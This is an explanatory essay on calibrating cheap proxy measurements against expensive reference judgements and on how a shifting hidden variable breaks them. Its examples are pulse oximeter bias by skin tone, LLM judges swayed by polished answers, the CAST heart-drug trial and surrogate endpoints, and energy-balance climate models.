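# Cheap evaluations calibrated against expensive judgements, and how they fail when a hidden variable shifts

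## How a cheap measure is calibrated, and what a hidden variable does to it

A proxy measurement is a cheap measurement that people use in place of an expensive one. Doctors read a blood marker because waiting to see which patients die takes years, and software developers run automated tests because a careful review by a colleague takes an afternoon. People usually calibrate the proxy first, by taking both measurements on a limited set of cases and working out how one relates to the other. After that, they use the proxy alone. Medicine, statistics and machine learning each have a literature on when this is safe. All three face the difficulty that the relation can change after calibration, for reasons that appear in neither measurement.

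The cheap measurement is the proxy, S, and the expensive one is the reference judgement, Y, which may also contain errors. For example, S could be the reading from a pulse oximeter, which clips onto a fingertip, shines light of two wavelengths through it, and estimates from the absorption how much of the haemoglobin in the arteries carries oxygen. Y would then come from a sample of arterial blood, which takes a needle, a trained person and a laboratory machine. Recorded inputs, X, are other facts that help to convert S into an estimate of Y, such as the model of the device.

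Skin tone also affects the reading, and the device doesn't correct for it. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, took 11,018 readings from 903 intensive-care patients in England and paired each with a blood sample taken at the same time. They tested five fingertip models that the National Health Service had supplied for home use during the covid-19 pandemic. At the same true saturation, readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a patient with dark skin than for one with light skin. Even this small difference matters, because the guidance told home users to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. When true saturation was 92% or lower, the five devices read above 94% in 1.2 to 26.9% of cases for light skin and 7.6 to 62.2% for dark skin. The patients were critically ill, and poor circulation in their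 fingers may have made the bias larger than it would be at home.

Skin tone is here a hidden variable, U, which changes the relation between S and Y but is not an input to the conversion. A hidden variable can still be observable, and Martin and colleagues measured skin tone in a few moments with a handheld instrument. A regime is a set of conditions in which the hidden variable keeps roughly the same distribution. A clinic whose patients have a different mix of skin tones from the people in the original tests is therefore a new regime for the oximeter, even if the device and the blood test are unchanged.

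### Calibration and the error of an average

The rule that turns a proxy score into an estimate of the reference judgement is the calibration. In its ideal form it is a conditional average over the old regime:

f(S,X) = E[Y | S,X]

The function f gives the mean reference judgement among old-regime cases with the same proxy score and recorded inputs. People estimate it from a sample that includes both S and Y. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, do this for LLM judges, which are large language models that grade other models' outputs. They fit a curve that predicts a more expensive grader's verdict from the judge's score, and recommend adding response length as a recorded input because judges often favour long answers whatever their quality.

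Most users of a calibration want an average, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct. Write E′ for an average over the new regime. The error of the calibrated average there is

E′[Y] − E′[f(S,X)] = E′[Y − f(S,X)]

The quantity inside the last bracket is the residual, the reference judgement minus the calibrated estimate for the same item. The identity is exact because the difference of two averages is the average of the differences, and it holds for any f and any change between the regimes. A calibration transfers to a new regime if the mean residual there is zero. Because the residual contains Y, new proxy scores alone do not determine its mean, and estimating the mean directly requires at least a few new reference judgements.

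In the old regime the mean residual of the ideal f is zero by construction, since f is the old regime's own conditional average. A zero there is a product of the fitting and carries no information about other regimes. Landesberg and Narayan split the new-regime error further. Let μ be the true conditional average of Y in the old regime and μ′ the one in the new:

E′[Y − f(S,X)] = E′[μ′(S,X) − μ(S,X)] + E′[μ(S,X) − f(S,X)]

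The last term is estimation error, which shrinks as the calibration sample grows. The term before it is the change in the relation, and collecting more pairs from the old regime would not change it.

Landesberg and Narayan found a large error of this kind when they applied one calibration to several language model configurations, using the same prompts for each. For a configuration that they had set up to give poor, confusing answers, the calibrated average overstated quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 (a mean residual of −0.31).

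A mean residual of zero also guarantees little, because errors in opposite directions can cancel, leaving the overall average right but the estimates for particular groups wrong. The international standard for oximeters relies on an accuracy figure with a similar weakness. The figure is a root-mean-square error pooled over all readings, and random scatter dominates it. Martin and colleagues found no clear pattern in it across skin tones, even though the rate of missed low-oxygen cases rose steeply.

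### Covariate shift, extrapolation and a shift in the hidden variable

New conditions can disturb a calibration in three ways, and the remedies differ. In covariate shift, the mix of recorded inputs (here X and S) changes while the relation between those inputs and Y stays the same. Suppose the new regime contains more of some kind of case that the old regime also contained in fair numbers. If f is the true conditional average, it remains correct for the new cases. If f is a cruder approximation, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relation, it will fit best where the old cases were dense and worse where the new ones are. The analyst can correct this by reweighting, which means weighting each old case by the frequency of its inputs in the new regime divided by their frequency in the old, and then fitting f again. Both frequencies come from recorded inputs, so the correction needs no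 new reference judgements.

The weights exist only where the old regime has cases to weight. When new inputs lie outside the calibrated range, f is extrapolating, and its values there depend on the shape of curve the analyst chose. Oximeters have this problem too. Aoki, Barrant and colleagues (2023) explain in *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment* that manufacturers calibrate the more reliable devices on healthy volunteers whose blood oxygen they deliberately lower. They can lower it only so far, and below that limit the calibration is usually an extrapolation, even though those are the readings at which a patient is in most danger. An analyst can at least detect extrapolation by comparing the old and new inputs, and can correct it by collecting reference judgements in the uncovered range.

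A shift in U changes the relation itself. The calibration is an average over the hidden variable:

E[Y | S,X] = Σᵤ E[Y | S,X,U=u] · P(U=u | S,X)

Even if each term E[Y | S,X,U=u] is stable, a change in the probabilities that weight the terms changes the left-hand side, and the old f is wrong for the new regime. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl et al., 2024) formally states the assumption that the distribution of U differs between regimes while the distribution of everything else given U stays the same. Its example is diagnosis from a radiological image, where demographic variables affect both the image and the diagnosis. When two hospitals serve different populations, a classifier from one may fail at the other, and methods built for covariate shift will not correct this.

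*Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020) gives a simpler case. A model learns to predict heart disease from obesity in the general population, and a clinic then applies it to recent smokers. Smokers have a different risk at any given weight, so the learned relation no longer holds. If smoking is the only unrecorded difference between the groups, the risk given both weight and smoking is the same in each, so recording smoking gives a relation that holds for both. Whether a shift counts as covariate shift or as a changed relation therefore depends partly on which variables the data include.

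*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) shows that the categories of shift can also occur together. When U influences both the inputs and the outcome, a change in U alone can alter the distribution of the inputs, the distribution of the outcome and the relation between them. In the paper's simulation, the outcome rises with the input within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data slopes downwards because environments with different values of U lie in different parts of the plot. So an analyst who sees the input distribution change and reweights for it may correct only a side effect of the change in U and leave the main error in place.

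Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate these effects by comparing error rates on inputs that are common in both regimes. They use census data and a model that predicts whether a person has a job. The model was right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where it was trained, and for 61% in Maryland. When the shared inputs are given the same weights in both states, any remaining difference in error must come from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. The rest of the drop comes from the mix of inputs. The comparison needs some outcomes from Maryland. When the relation has changed, Cai and colleagues suggest collecting new labels or looking for further inputs that make the relation stable again.

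*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites a survey of empirical shifts in which changes in the relation between inputs and labels were the main cause of lost performance. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) reports that such changes are prevalent in tabular data, where important variables are often missing, while shifts in image recognition are mostly in the inputs, since people label the same picture consistently.

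### A grader and polished answers

A small example with invented numbers shows how large the error can become. An automated grader marks answers as pass or fail, and the reference judgement is an expert's verdict of correct or wrong. The hidden variable is polish, or how well written the answer is.

Polished writing is a realistic example of a hidden variable. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists a preference for elaborate, well-written or long answers among the known biases of LLM judges. Good style can also accompany poor substance. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), language models took the exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examining committee found their style and language exceptionally good, but none of them produced a judgment that was consistent, logically sound and based on the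 appropriate provisions.

The invented grader passes 90% of correct answers, however they are written. It fails 90% of wrong answers in plain prose but only 40% of wrong answers that are polished. Correct and wrong answers are equally likely to be polished. In the old regime, 20% of answers are polished and 60% are correct. In the new regime, 80% are polished and 50% are correct.

The grader's sensitivity, the share of good items that it passes, is 0.90 in both regimes. Its specificity, the share of bad items that it fails, depends on the mix of styles. Specificity is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80 in the old regime and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50 in the new one. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is 0 for a grader that carries no information and 1 for a perfect one. It falls from 0.70 to 0.40 even though the grader has not changed.

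The calibration f is fitted on the old regime. Out of 100 answers there, the grader passes 54 correct and 8 wrong ones, and fails 6 correct and 32 wrong ones. A passed answer is therefore correct with probability 54/62 = 0.871, and a failed answer is correct with probability 6/38 = 0.158. These two probabilities define f. Averaging f over the answers in the old regime gives 0.62 × 0.871 + 0.38 × 0.158 = 0.60, the true share of correct answers. In the new regime the pass rate is 0.70, so f gives an estimated share of 0.70 × 0.871 + 0.30 × 0.158 = 0.657.

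| | Old regime | New regime |
|---|---|---|
| Polished answers | 20% | 80% |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Pass rate | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Agreement with the expert | 86% | 70% |
| Probability that a pass is correct | 0.871 | 0.643 |
| Probability that a fail is correct | 0.158 | 0.167 |
| Calibrated estimate of share correct | 0.60 | 0.657 |
| True share correct | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The estimate rises by almost six points while the true value falls by ten. The mean residual is 0.50 − 0.657 = −0.157, and nearly all of it comes from the passes, of which only 64% are now correct. Reweighting the old answers so that 70% of them are passes still gives 0.657, because those passes contain the old mix of plain and polished work.

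Only part of the error comes from polish. If the share of correct answers falls to 50% and the styles stay the same, the pass rate is 0.55 and the calibrated estimate is 0.550, which is five points too high. When wrong answers become more common, they make up a larger share of the passes, and f does not account for this. If only the polish changes and the share of correct answers stays at 60%, the estimate is 0.686, an error of nearly nine points. Together, the two changes cause a slightly larger error than the sum of their separate errors.

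Landesberg and Narayan used a real judge to measure the effect of the share of positives alone. They kept the test data at about 51% positive and varied the share in the calibration data. The bias was −0.14 when 30% of the calibration set was positive and +0.14 when 70% was. Correction formulas based on sensitivity and specificity avoid this part of the error, as long as those two rates stay the same.

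If polish were recorded, it would become part of X, and each style would have its own pair of probabilities. That would remove the error completely if only polish changed. In the full example, the estimate falls only to 0.577, because whatever made the answers worse, perhaps harder questions, is a second hidden variable.

### Why agreement in the old regime is no protection

An agreement of 86% is good evidence for the grader in the old regime, but it doesn't show how the grader will perform in the new one. A hypothetical second grader, whose verdicts don't depend on style, passes 90% of correct answers and fails 80% of wrong ones, whether plain or polished. On the old regime's answers, it has the same expected counts of 54, 8, 6 and 32. It therefore has the same agreement, the same 0.71 correlation with the expert, and the same value for every other statistic that uses only scores and verdicts.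 In the new regime, however, the calibrated estimate is 0.657 from the first grader and 0.550 from the second. A larger validation study in the old regime would describe both graders more precisely but wouldn't tell them apart unless someone recorded polish.

High agreement means the hidden variable can be doing only limited damage at its old distribution, but it sets no limit on the damage at another. The rarer a troublesome value of U is in the old regime, the less it can lower the agreement there. If 2% of the old answers had been polished instead of 20%, the old agreement would have been almost 90%, and the new regime would have been just as bad. Medical statisticians hold a related view about markers that stand in for clinical outcomes. *Evaluation of six months sputum culture conversion as a surrogate endpoint*, on a tuberculosis trial, describes it as clearly established that a marker's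 association with the true outcome does not make the marker valid, since the aim is to predict a treatment's effect on that outcome.

A user may learn more from how the errors split by type than from their total. In the example, 8 of the 14 disagreements in the old regime (57%) are wrong answers that passed. *SLMJury* (2026), which examines small language models as judges, reports that roughly 60 to 65% of the errors made by its three best judges were also incorrect answers that they accepted. A grader that errs mostly in this direction is vulnerable to anything that makes wrong answers more common or harder to recognise.

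### Constant gaps and moving gaps

A proxy does not have to match its reference. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is still useful once its owner knows to subtract them. Calibration removes consistent gaps like this one, almost regardless of their size.

Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, use a simple error model that makes the condition precise. Their subject is official records of disaster losses, in which local reporting practices distort the figures. In the notation used so far the model is S = Y + αA, where A is 1 for a case with distorted reporting and 0 for one without, and α is the size of the distortion. Let p be the share of distorted cases in the old regime and p′ the share in the new. The average gap in the old regime is αp. An analyst who subtracts it from every score is left, in the new regime, with a mean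 residual of

E′[Y − (S − αp)] = α(p − p′)

If p′ equals p, the error is zero, however large α is. If p′ differs from p, the gap has changed, and the subtraction is wrong by the amount of the change. The gap may also vary along the scale while staying the same between regimes, and a calibration curve can correct for that. All five oximeters read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones, which a better curve could in principle correct for everybody. But no single curve can correct the part of the error that depends on skin tone for two populations with different skin tones.

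The gap between the grader's raw pass rate and the true share of correct answers differs between the two regimes. In the old regime it is only 0.62 − 0.60 = 0.02, because the 8 wrong answers that pass nearly cancel the 6 correct ones that fail. Such a small gap is therefore not a reason to skip calibration. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that an imperfect judge's raw pass rate tends to be too high when few answers are correct and too low when most are, so the gap changes with the share of correct answers even if sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. In the new regime, both that share and the specificity are lower, and the gap is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. Subtracting the old gap of 0.02 from the new pass rate would leave an error of 0.18.

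Comparisons between systems go wrong in the same way. A constant gap cancels when one score is subtracted from another, which is why people often trust a crude measure to rank systems when they would not trust its absolute scores. Suppose the two regimes are two language models, one that writes plainly and is right 60% of the time and another that writes beautifully and is right 50% of the time. The grader ranks the worse model first, with a raw pass rate of 0.70 against 0.62 for the better one. Calibration changes these scores to 0.657 and 0.60, which leaves the order the same.

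## Heart drugs that improved the marker and raised deaths

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra, early heartbeats that begin in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients often don't notice them, but a portable recorder called a Holter monitor can count them over a day. In the 1980s cardiologists regarded a high count as a sign that a patient might die suddenly, and they had drugs that lowered the count. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether lowering it also saved lives. More than twice as many patients died on two of the trial's drugs, encainide and flecainide, as on placebo.

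Here the proxy, S, is the count of extra heartbeats, and the reference judgement, Y, is death, so low values of both are good. Medical researchers call this kind of proxy a surrogate endpoint.

### Why the count looked like a good marker

The evidence came from studies that followed patients after a heart attack. In the cohort described in *Which postinfarction ventricular arrhythmias should be treated?*, 26% of patients had ten or more extra beats an hour, and they were 2.6 times as likely as the rest to die within a year. Patients whose extra beats came in pairs or runs were 3.2 times as likely to die as those without them. Frequent extra beats still predicted death after adjustment for other risk factors. Drugs could control about 90% of these arrhythmias.

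Extra beats also tend to occur in badly damaged hearts, which are dangerous for other reasons. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Post-Infarction Program* (2010), a summary of another cohort, gives a relative risk of death of 1.6 for ten or more extra beats an hour and 2.4 for a weakly pumping heart. If the damage causes both the beats and the deaths, removing the beats may do little good. Beta blockers, another group of heart drugs, were already known to reduce deaths, but nobody knew whether they did so by suppressing arrhythmias.

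### How the trial worked

A pilot study that began in 1982 compared four drugs with placebo in 500 patients, and the full trial began enrolling in 1987. The sponsor's description, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, gives the entry rules. Patients needed at least six extra beats an hour on a recording of 18 hours or more. They also needed an ejection fraction (the share of its blood the ventricle pumps out with each beat) of 0.55 or less, or 0.40 or less if the heart attack was at least 90 days old. The investigators excluded people whose arrhythmias caused serious symptoms.

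Before randomisation, doctors openly gave each patient the study drugs to find one that worked. Only patients who tolerated a drug and responded to it were randomised. A response meant a fall of at least 80% in extra beats and at least 90% in runs of rapid beats. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase, and 1,727 of them (75%) had responded and been randomly assigned to active drug or placebo. The trial therefore compared drug and placebo only in patients whose marker had already improved on a drug.

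*Preliminary report* (1989) reported that the investigators had stopped the encainide and flecainide arms after 56 of 730 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals after an average of ten months as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
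|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The third drug, moricizine, continued in a second trial, which also stopped early because of excess deaths.

Suppose a doctor accepted the relative risk of 1.6 and assumed that suppressing the beats would remove the extra risk. As a rough calculation, the doctor would have predicted a death rate on the drugs of 3.5% divided by 1.6, or about 2.2%. The actual rate was 8.3%, so the mean residual among treated patients was about six percentage points.

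In the two trials together, the rate of arrhythmic death among patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress was 0.59 times the rate among patients whose beats were hard to suppress. Without a placebo arm, even someone with data from treated patients might have concluded from this difference that the drugs saved lives, but the patients who responded were already at lower risk before treatment.

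### What probably killed the patients

The leading explanation involves ischaemia, a shortage of blood supply to the heart muscle. In *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995) counted each patient's first event: a sudden death or cardiac arrest, a non-fatal heart attack, or new or worsening angina. The treated group had 131 first events and the placebo group had 129, but 55 were fatal in the treated group, against 17 on placebo. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the drugs made episodes of ischaemia fatal when patients would otherwise have survived them.

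The analysis was retrospective and assumed that the non-fatal events were ischaemic. It also does not fit well with the trial's separate counts of recurrent heart attacks and angina, which showed no difference between the groups. Other evidence supports it, however. Of the deaths from other heart causes, 11 on the drugs and 3 on placebo followed a new heart attack with shock. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* (2025) cites a relative risk of death in CAST patients of 8.7 after a non-Q-wave heart attack and 1.7 after a Q-wave attack. Non-Q-wave attacks often leave living muscle short of blood.

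Animal experiments suggest how this could happen at ordinary doses. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, a review of flecainide, describes a comparison of dogs with acute ischaemia and dogs with healed heart attacks. Flecainide reached half its maximum effect in provoking dangerous rhythms at 0.75 micromoles per litre in the first group and 17 in the second. The therapeutic range in people is about 0.5 to 1.7. In the dogs with acute ischaemia, the dangerous rhythm was usually ventricular fibrillation, an uncoordinated quivering that stops the heart from pumping.

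The hidden variable, U, is any effect the drug has on death other than by changing the number of extra beats. The original evidence came from untreated patients, for whom this effect was always zero, so their data contained no sign of it. Recording who took the drug would not have helped, because a calibration fitted only to untreated people can't be used to estimate the effect of treatment. A Holter recording from a treated patient may also look excellent until an episode of ischaemia begins.

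If ischaemia is the cause, the size of the hidden effect depends on which patients take the drug. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (2025) points out that few CAST patients had received treatment to restore blood flow (19% angioplasty and another 19% bypass surgery). *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) accepts the warning against flecainide after a heart attack but argues that doctors went beyond the trial's evidence by extending the warning to other kinds of heart disease. Neither argument shows that the drug is safe in those patients.

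### Prentice's criterion

Four months before the preliminary CAST report, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict definition of a surrogate. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. If Z is 1 for treated patients and 0 for untreated ones, the central condition is

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

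The treatment must affect the surrogate, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. Once the surrogate's value is known, also knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve the prediction.

Data from untreated patients show only how the risk of death varies with extra beats in the absence of the drug, P(Y | S, Z=0). The criterion requires this relationship to be the same in treated patients, P(Y | S, Z=1), which can't be determined from untreated patients alone. Even if extra beats predicted death perfectly in untreated patients, a drug could kill patients whose extra beats it had eliminated.

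The consequence for the average treatment effect follows from a short calculation. Let f(S) be the death rate among untreated patients with a given count, E[Y | S, Z=0]. Averaged over the untreated group, f(S) equals the group's death rate, so

E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0] = (E[f(S) | Z=1] − E[f(S) | Z=0]) + E[Y − f(S) | Z=1]

The bracketed difference is the benefit or harm that the marker predicts. The last term is the mean residual among treated patients, as in the identity for any calibrated average, and is zero if Prentice's condition holds. In the rough calculation for CAST, the predicted effect was a fall of 1.3 points, and adding a residual of about six points gives a rise of nearly five.

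The residual can differ from zero even when a drug is harmless. Suppose heart damage causes both the extra beats and the deaths, and a drug removes the beats without affecting the damage. A treated patient with a low count then has a worse heart than an untreated patient with the same count. The function f predicts a benefit, but the true effect is zero, so the residual cancels the prediction. In CAST, mortality rose with the frequency of extra beats among patients on the drugs, but not among those on placebo.

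Researchers can test Prentice's condition in a trial that records deaths, but the surrogate was supposed to replace such trials. Even if the trial finds no significant leftover effect of treatment, the effect may not be zero, particularly if the trial is small. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (2024) calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events in trials* explains that a marker can meet the criteria for one intervention and fail them for another, so a successful test applies only to the treatment studied.

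### The surrogate paradox

CAST resembles what statisticians call the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate, better values of the surrogate go with better outcomes, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. In *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates*, VanderWeele (2013) proves that this can happen only if at least one of three things is true. The treatment may harm the outcome directly, bypassing the surrogate. Some other factor may influence both the surrogate and the outcome, so that their association differs from the effect of changing the surrogate. Or the treatment may fail to improve the surrogate in the same people in whom the surrogate affects the outcome, which VanderWeele calls a lack of transitivity.

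An invented example shows the last possibility, with higher values of S and Y being better. In 70% of people, a treatment raises S by 2, and each unit of S adds 0.1 to Y. In the other 30%, it lowers S by 2, and each unit of S adds 1 to Y. On average, S rises by 0.8 but Y falls by 0.46, even though the treatment affects Y only through S and raising S improves Y in everybody.

Anyone who wants to exclude the paradox has to rule out all three routes. A sufficient set of conditions, again with high values good, applies within each group of people who share the same values of every common cause of S and Y:

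- The treatment shifts the distribution of S upwards or leaves it alone.
- The average of Y never falls as S rises.
- At any fixed S, the treatment does not lower the average of Y.

Under these conditions, the treatment cannot lower the average of Y in any group. Randomisation gives the treated and untreated arms the same expected mix of groups, so the treatment cannot lower the overall average either. The conditions guarantee only the direction of the effect, and the estimate of its size can still be badly wrong.

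In CAST, every randomised patient had responded to the drugs in the open phase, as far as a recording could show, which largely rules out a failure of transitivity. Heart damage probably distorted the association between abnormal beats and deaths, but this could explain the extra deaths only if suppressing the beats was itself harmful. A direct harmful effect of the drugs is more plausible, and the evidence on ischaemia supports it. Neither the earlier cohorts nor the Holter recordings could have shown whether the drugs had such an effect.

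### Validation across many trials

One remedy is to study treatments that researchers have already tested against both endpoints. For trial i, let αᵢ be the estimated effect on the surrogate and βᵢ the estimated effect on the true outcome. Analysts fit a line through the trials:

βᵢ = γ₀ + γ₁αᵢ + uᵢ

The term uᵢ is the part of a treatment's effect on the outcome that its effect on the surrogate does not explain, including any direct effect. If every treatment has the same direct effect, the intercept γ₀ includes it and the surrogate still predicts well. If direct effects differ, the points scatter around the line, so the method measures how much the hidden variable has varied among past treatments. Beta blockers reduced deaths, while encainide and flecainide suppressed extra beats and increased deaths, so no line based on suppression alone could predict both results well.

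Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, distinguish two measures of fit. The patient-level R² measures how closely the surrogate and the outcome are associated in individuals, and the trial-level R² measures how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. A surrogate can have a high patient-level R² and a low trial-level R². The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which analysts can conclude that the true outcome will also improve. Weir and Taylor quote British guidance under which patient-level association is not sufficient, particularly when it comes from a single trial.

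Regulators nevertheless approve some drugs on surrogates before survival data are available. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that the United States Food and Drug Administration approved this way between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life for 20 of them (43%). Some of the other 26 still had unfinished trials, so the surrogate was not necessarily misleading in all of them, but an approval can rest on the surrogate alone for more than five years.

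Online companies use the same method to choose fast measures, such as clicks, as proxies for slow ones, such as a customer's value over a year. They have far more experiments than medicine, but the evidence can still be limited. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) analysed 262 experiments at the retailer Zalando. Because a few experiments dominated the fit, all 262 provided only about as much information as ten for the typical proxy. True effects accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in measured effects on the slow outcome.

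Provenzano also notes that each experiment in such an archive estimates both effects from the same customers, so a chance imbalance can move both estimates together. The estimates would then be correlated across experiments even if no treatment had any effect. Removing this shared error gives a better estimate of how the true effects are related, but in Provenzano's simulations it often made the choice among proxies worse. The share of pairs of proxies ranked correctly fell from 0.82 without a correction to 0.64 with the most aggressive one. The shared error reflects how closely the two measures are correlated in individual customers, and in this archive that correlation helped to identify the better proxies. An association among individuals can therefore help to choose a proxy, even though it cannot establish that the proxy is valid.

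A new treatment may still have a direct effect unlike any in the archive. In *proxymate*, a framework for checking proxies at Meta, Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) treat a distinct intervention as a possible new domain, where the old relation between proxy and outcome may not hold. In two of the six applications they describe, the checks ruled out every candidate proxy.

### The surrogate index and its assumptions

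Another remedy is to measure more of the routes by which a treatment could act. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2026), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term outcomes into one prediction of a long-term outcome. The method uses two sets of data. An observational sample contains the short-term outcomes S, background characteristics X and the long-term outcome Y, and analysts use it to estimate

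h(S,X) = E[Y | S,X]

An experimental sample contains S, X and the randomly assigned treatment, but Y has not happened yet. The analysts estimate the long-term effect by calculating h for each person and subtracting the control group's average h from the treated group's.

Besides randomisation, this requires two assumptions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that once S and X are known, also knowing the treatment doesn't help predict Y. This is Prentice's condition applied to a set of measures. Comparability means that the relation of Y to S and X is the same in the observational and experimental samples.

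Athey and colleagues applied the method to a job-training experiment in California whose long-term results were already known. From employment rates in the first year and a half, they estimated the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, and the estimate agreed well with the measured effect. Its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate, because the index leaves out variation in later employment that the early outcomes cannot predict. This is good evidence that the method can work when the short-term and long-term outcomes are the same quantity measured at different times, but extra heartbeats are much more loosely related to death.

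Adding measures makes surrogacy more plausible, but only if they capture the routes by which the treatment acts. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, consider complete surrogacy implausible in many settings and assume instead that the recorded outcomes are noisy signs of an unobserved state. With one such state and k equally noisy proxies, ordinary regression recovers this fraction of the true effect:

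kσ²ₛ / (kσ²ₛ + σ²ₑ)

Here σ²ₛ is the variance of the state and σ²ₑ is the variance of each proxy's noise. If the two are equal, one proxy recovers half the effect and nine recover 90%. But the model still assumes that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the unobserved state. A thousand Holter recordings would reduce the noise in the count of extra beats but would still miss a drug effect that appears only during ischaemia.

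Comparability can also fail because of any other hidden change between the two samples. Suppose that in the observational data each extra percentage point of early employment predicts 0.6 points of later employment. If a training programme raises early employment by 10 points, the index predicts a long-term gain of 6 points. But if the programme runs in a weaker job market, where early jobs last less long and each point leads to only 0.3 points of later employment, the true gain is 3 points. An equal fall in everyone's later employment would cancel out when participants are compared with non-participants, but the halved slope does not, and the early employment figures can look the same in both markets.

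## A one-equation climate model tuned to full climate simulations

The simplest estimate of future global warming also depends on a slope that researchers learn under one set of conditions and apply under another. When carbon dioxide in the air increases, the Earth loses less heat to space than it absorbs from the sun, and it warms until the two flows balance again. A full climate model simulates this by computing winds, clouds and ocean currents step by step on a three-dimensional grid. The deep ocean takes thousands of years to adjust, so research groups rarely run such a model until the warming stops. The energy-balance model replaces the whole simulation with one equation for the planet's averages:

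N = F − λT

N is the net flow of heat into the planet, in watts per square metre (W/m²). The forcing, F, is the imbalance that carbon dioxide and other agents cause directly, and T is the warming relative to the undisturbed state, in kelvin (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius. The feedback parameter, λ, is the extra heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming, including the effects of changes in clouds, water vapour and ice. Many climate papers write the equation with a plus sign and a negative λ. Here λ is always positive, so a larger λ means a more stable climate.

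Warming stops when N reaches zero. For the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, F₂ₓ, the final warming is therefore

T = F₂ₓ / λ

Climate scientists call this the equilibrium climate sensitivity. With an illustrative forcing of 4 W/m², a λ of 1.8 gives a sensitivity of 2.2 K and a λ of 1.2 gives 3.3 K. That difference is large compared with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's likely range of 2.5 to 4 K, as reported in *Statistical noise and missing forcing limit estimates of Earth's feedback* (Gyuleva, Knutti and colleagues, 2026).

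To fit λ to a full model, researchers quadruple its carbon dioxide all at once and run it for about 150 years. They plot each year's N against that year's T. As the simulated planet warms, N falls, and the points lie roughly on a straight line with slope −λ. The value of N where the line meets T = 0 is the forcing for quadrupled carbon dioxide, and half of that is the forcing for a doubling. After this one computationally demanding run, the equation can estimate the warming for any other forcing with almost no computation. This estimate is the proxy, and the full model's warming is the reference judgement, which may itself differ from what the Earth does.

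Other researchers have estimated λ from measurements, using λ = (F − N)/T, where F, N and T are the changes in forcing, heat uptake and temperature since the nineteenth century. In 2013, Otto and others used this method to estimate a sensitivity of 1.9 K. The method assumes that the λ of the past century and a half will also apply to the long-term response to carbon dioxide.

### The pattern effect

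The equation includes the average warming but not where it occurs. *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators* (2025) describes the pattern effect, which is how the climate's response depends on that location. For the same average warming, a warmer eastern Pacific tends to amplify warming, while a warmer western Pacific tends to stabilise the climate.

Andrews, Bodas-Salcedo and colleagues (2022) explain the mechanism in *On the Effect of Historical SST Patterns on Radiative Feedback*. Warm air rises to great heights over the tropical western Pacific. When the sea there warms, the rising air carries heat upwards and spreads it across the tropics at altitude, where it escapes to space efficiently. Warm air aloft also makes the lower atmosphere over the cooler eastern Pacific more stable, which favours low cloud that reflects sunlight. Both effects increase λ.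 In the eastern Pacific, air sinks, and sheets of low cloud lie beneath a layer of warmer air. If the sea warms there, some of the cloud disappears and more sunlight gets in. The heat stays near the surface, so the upper air warms little and λ is smaller.

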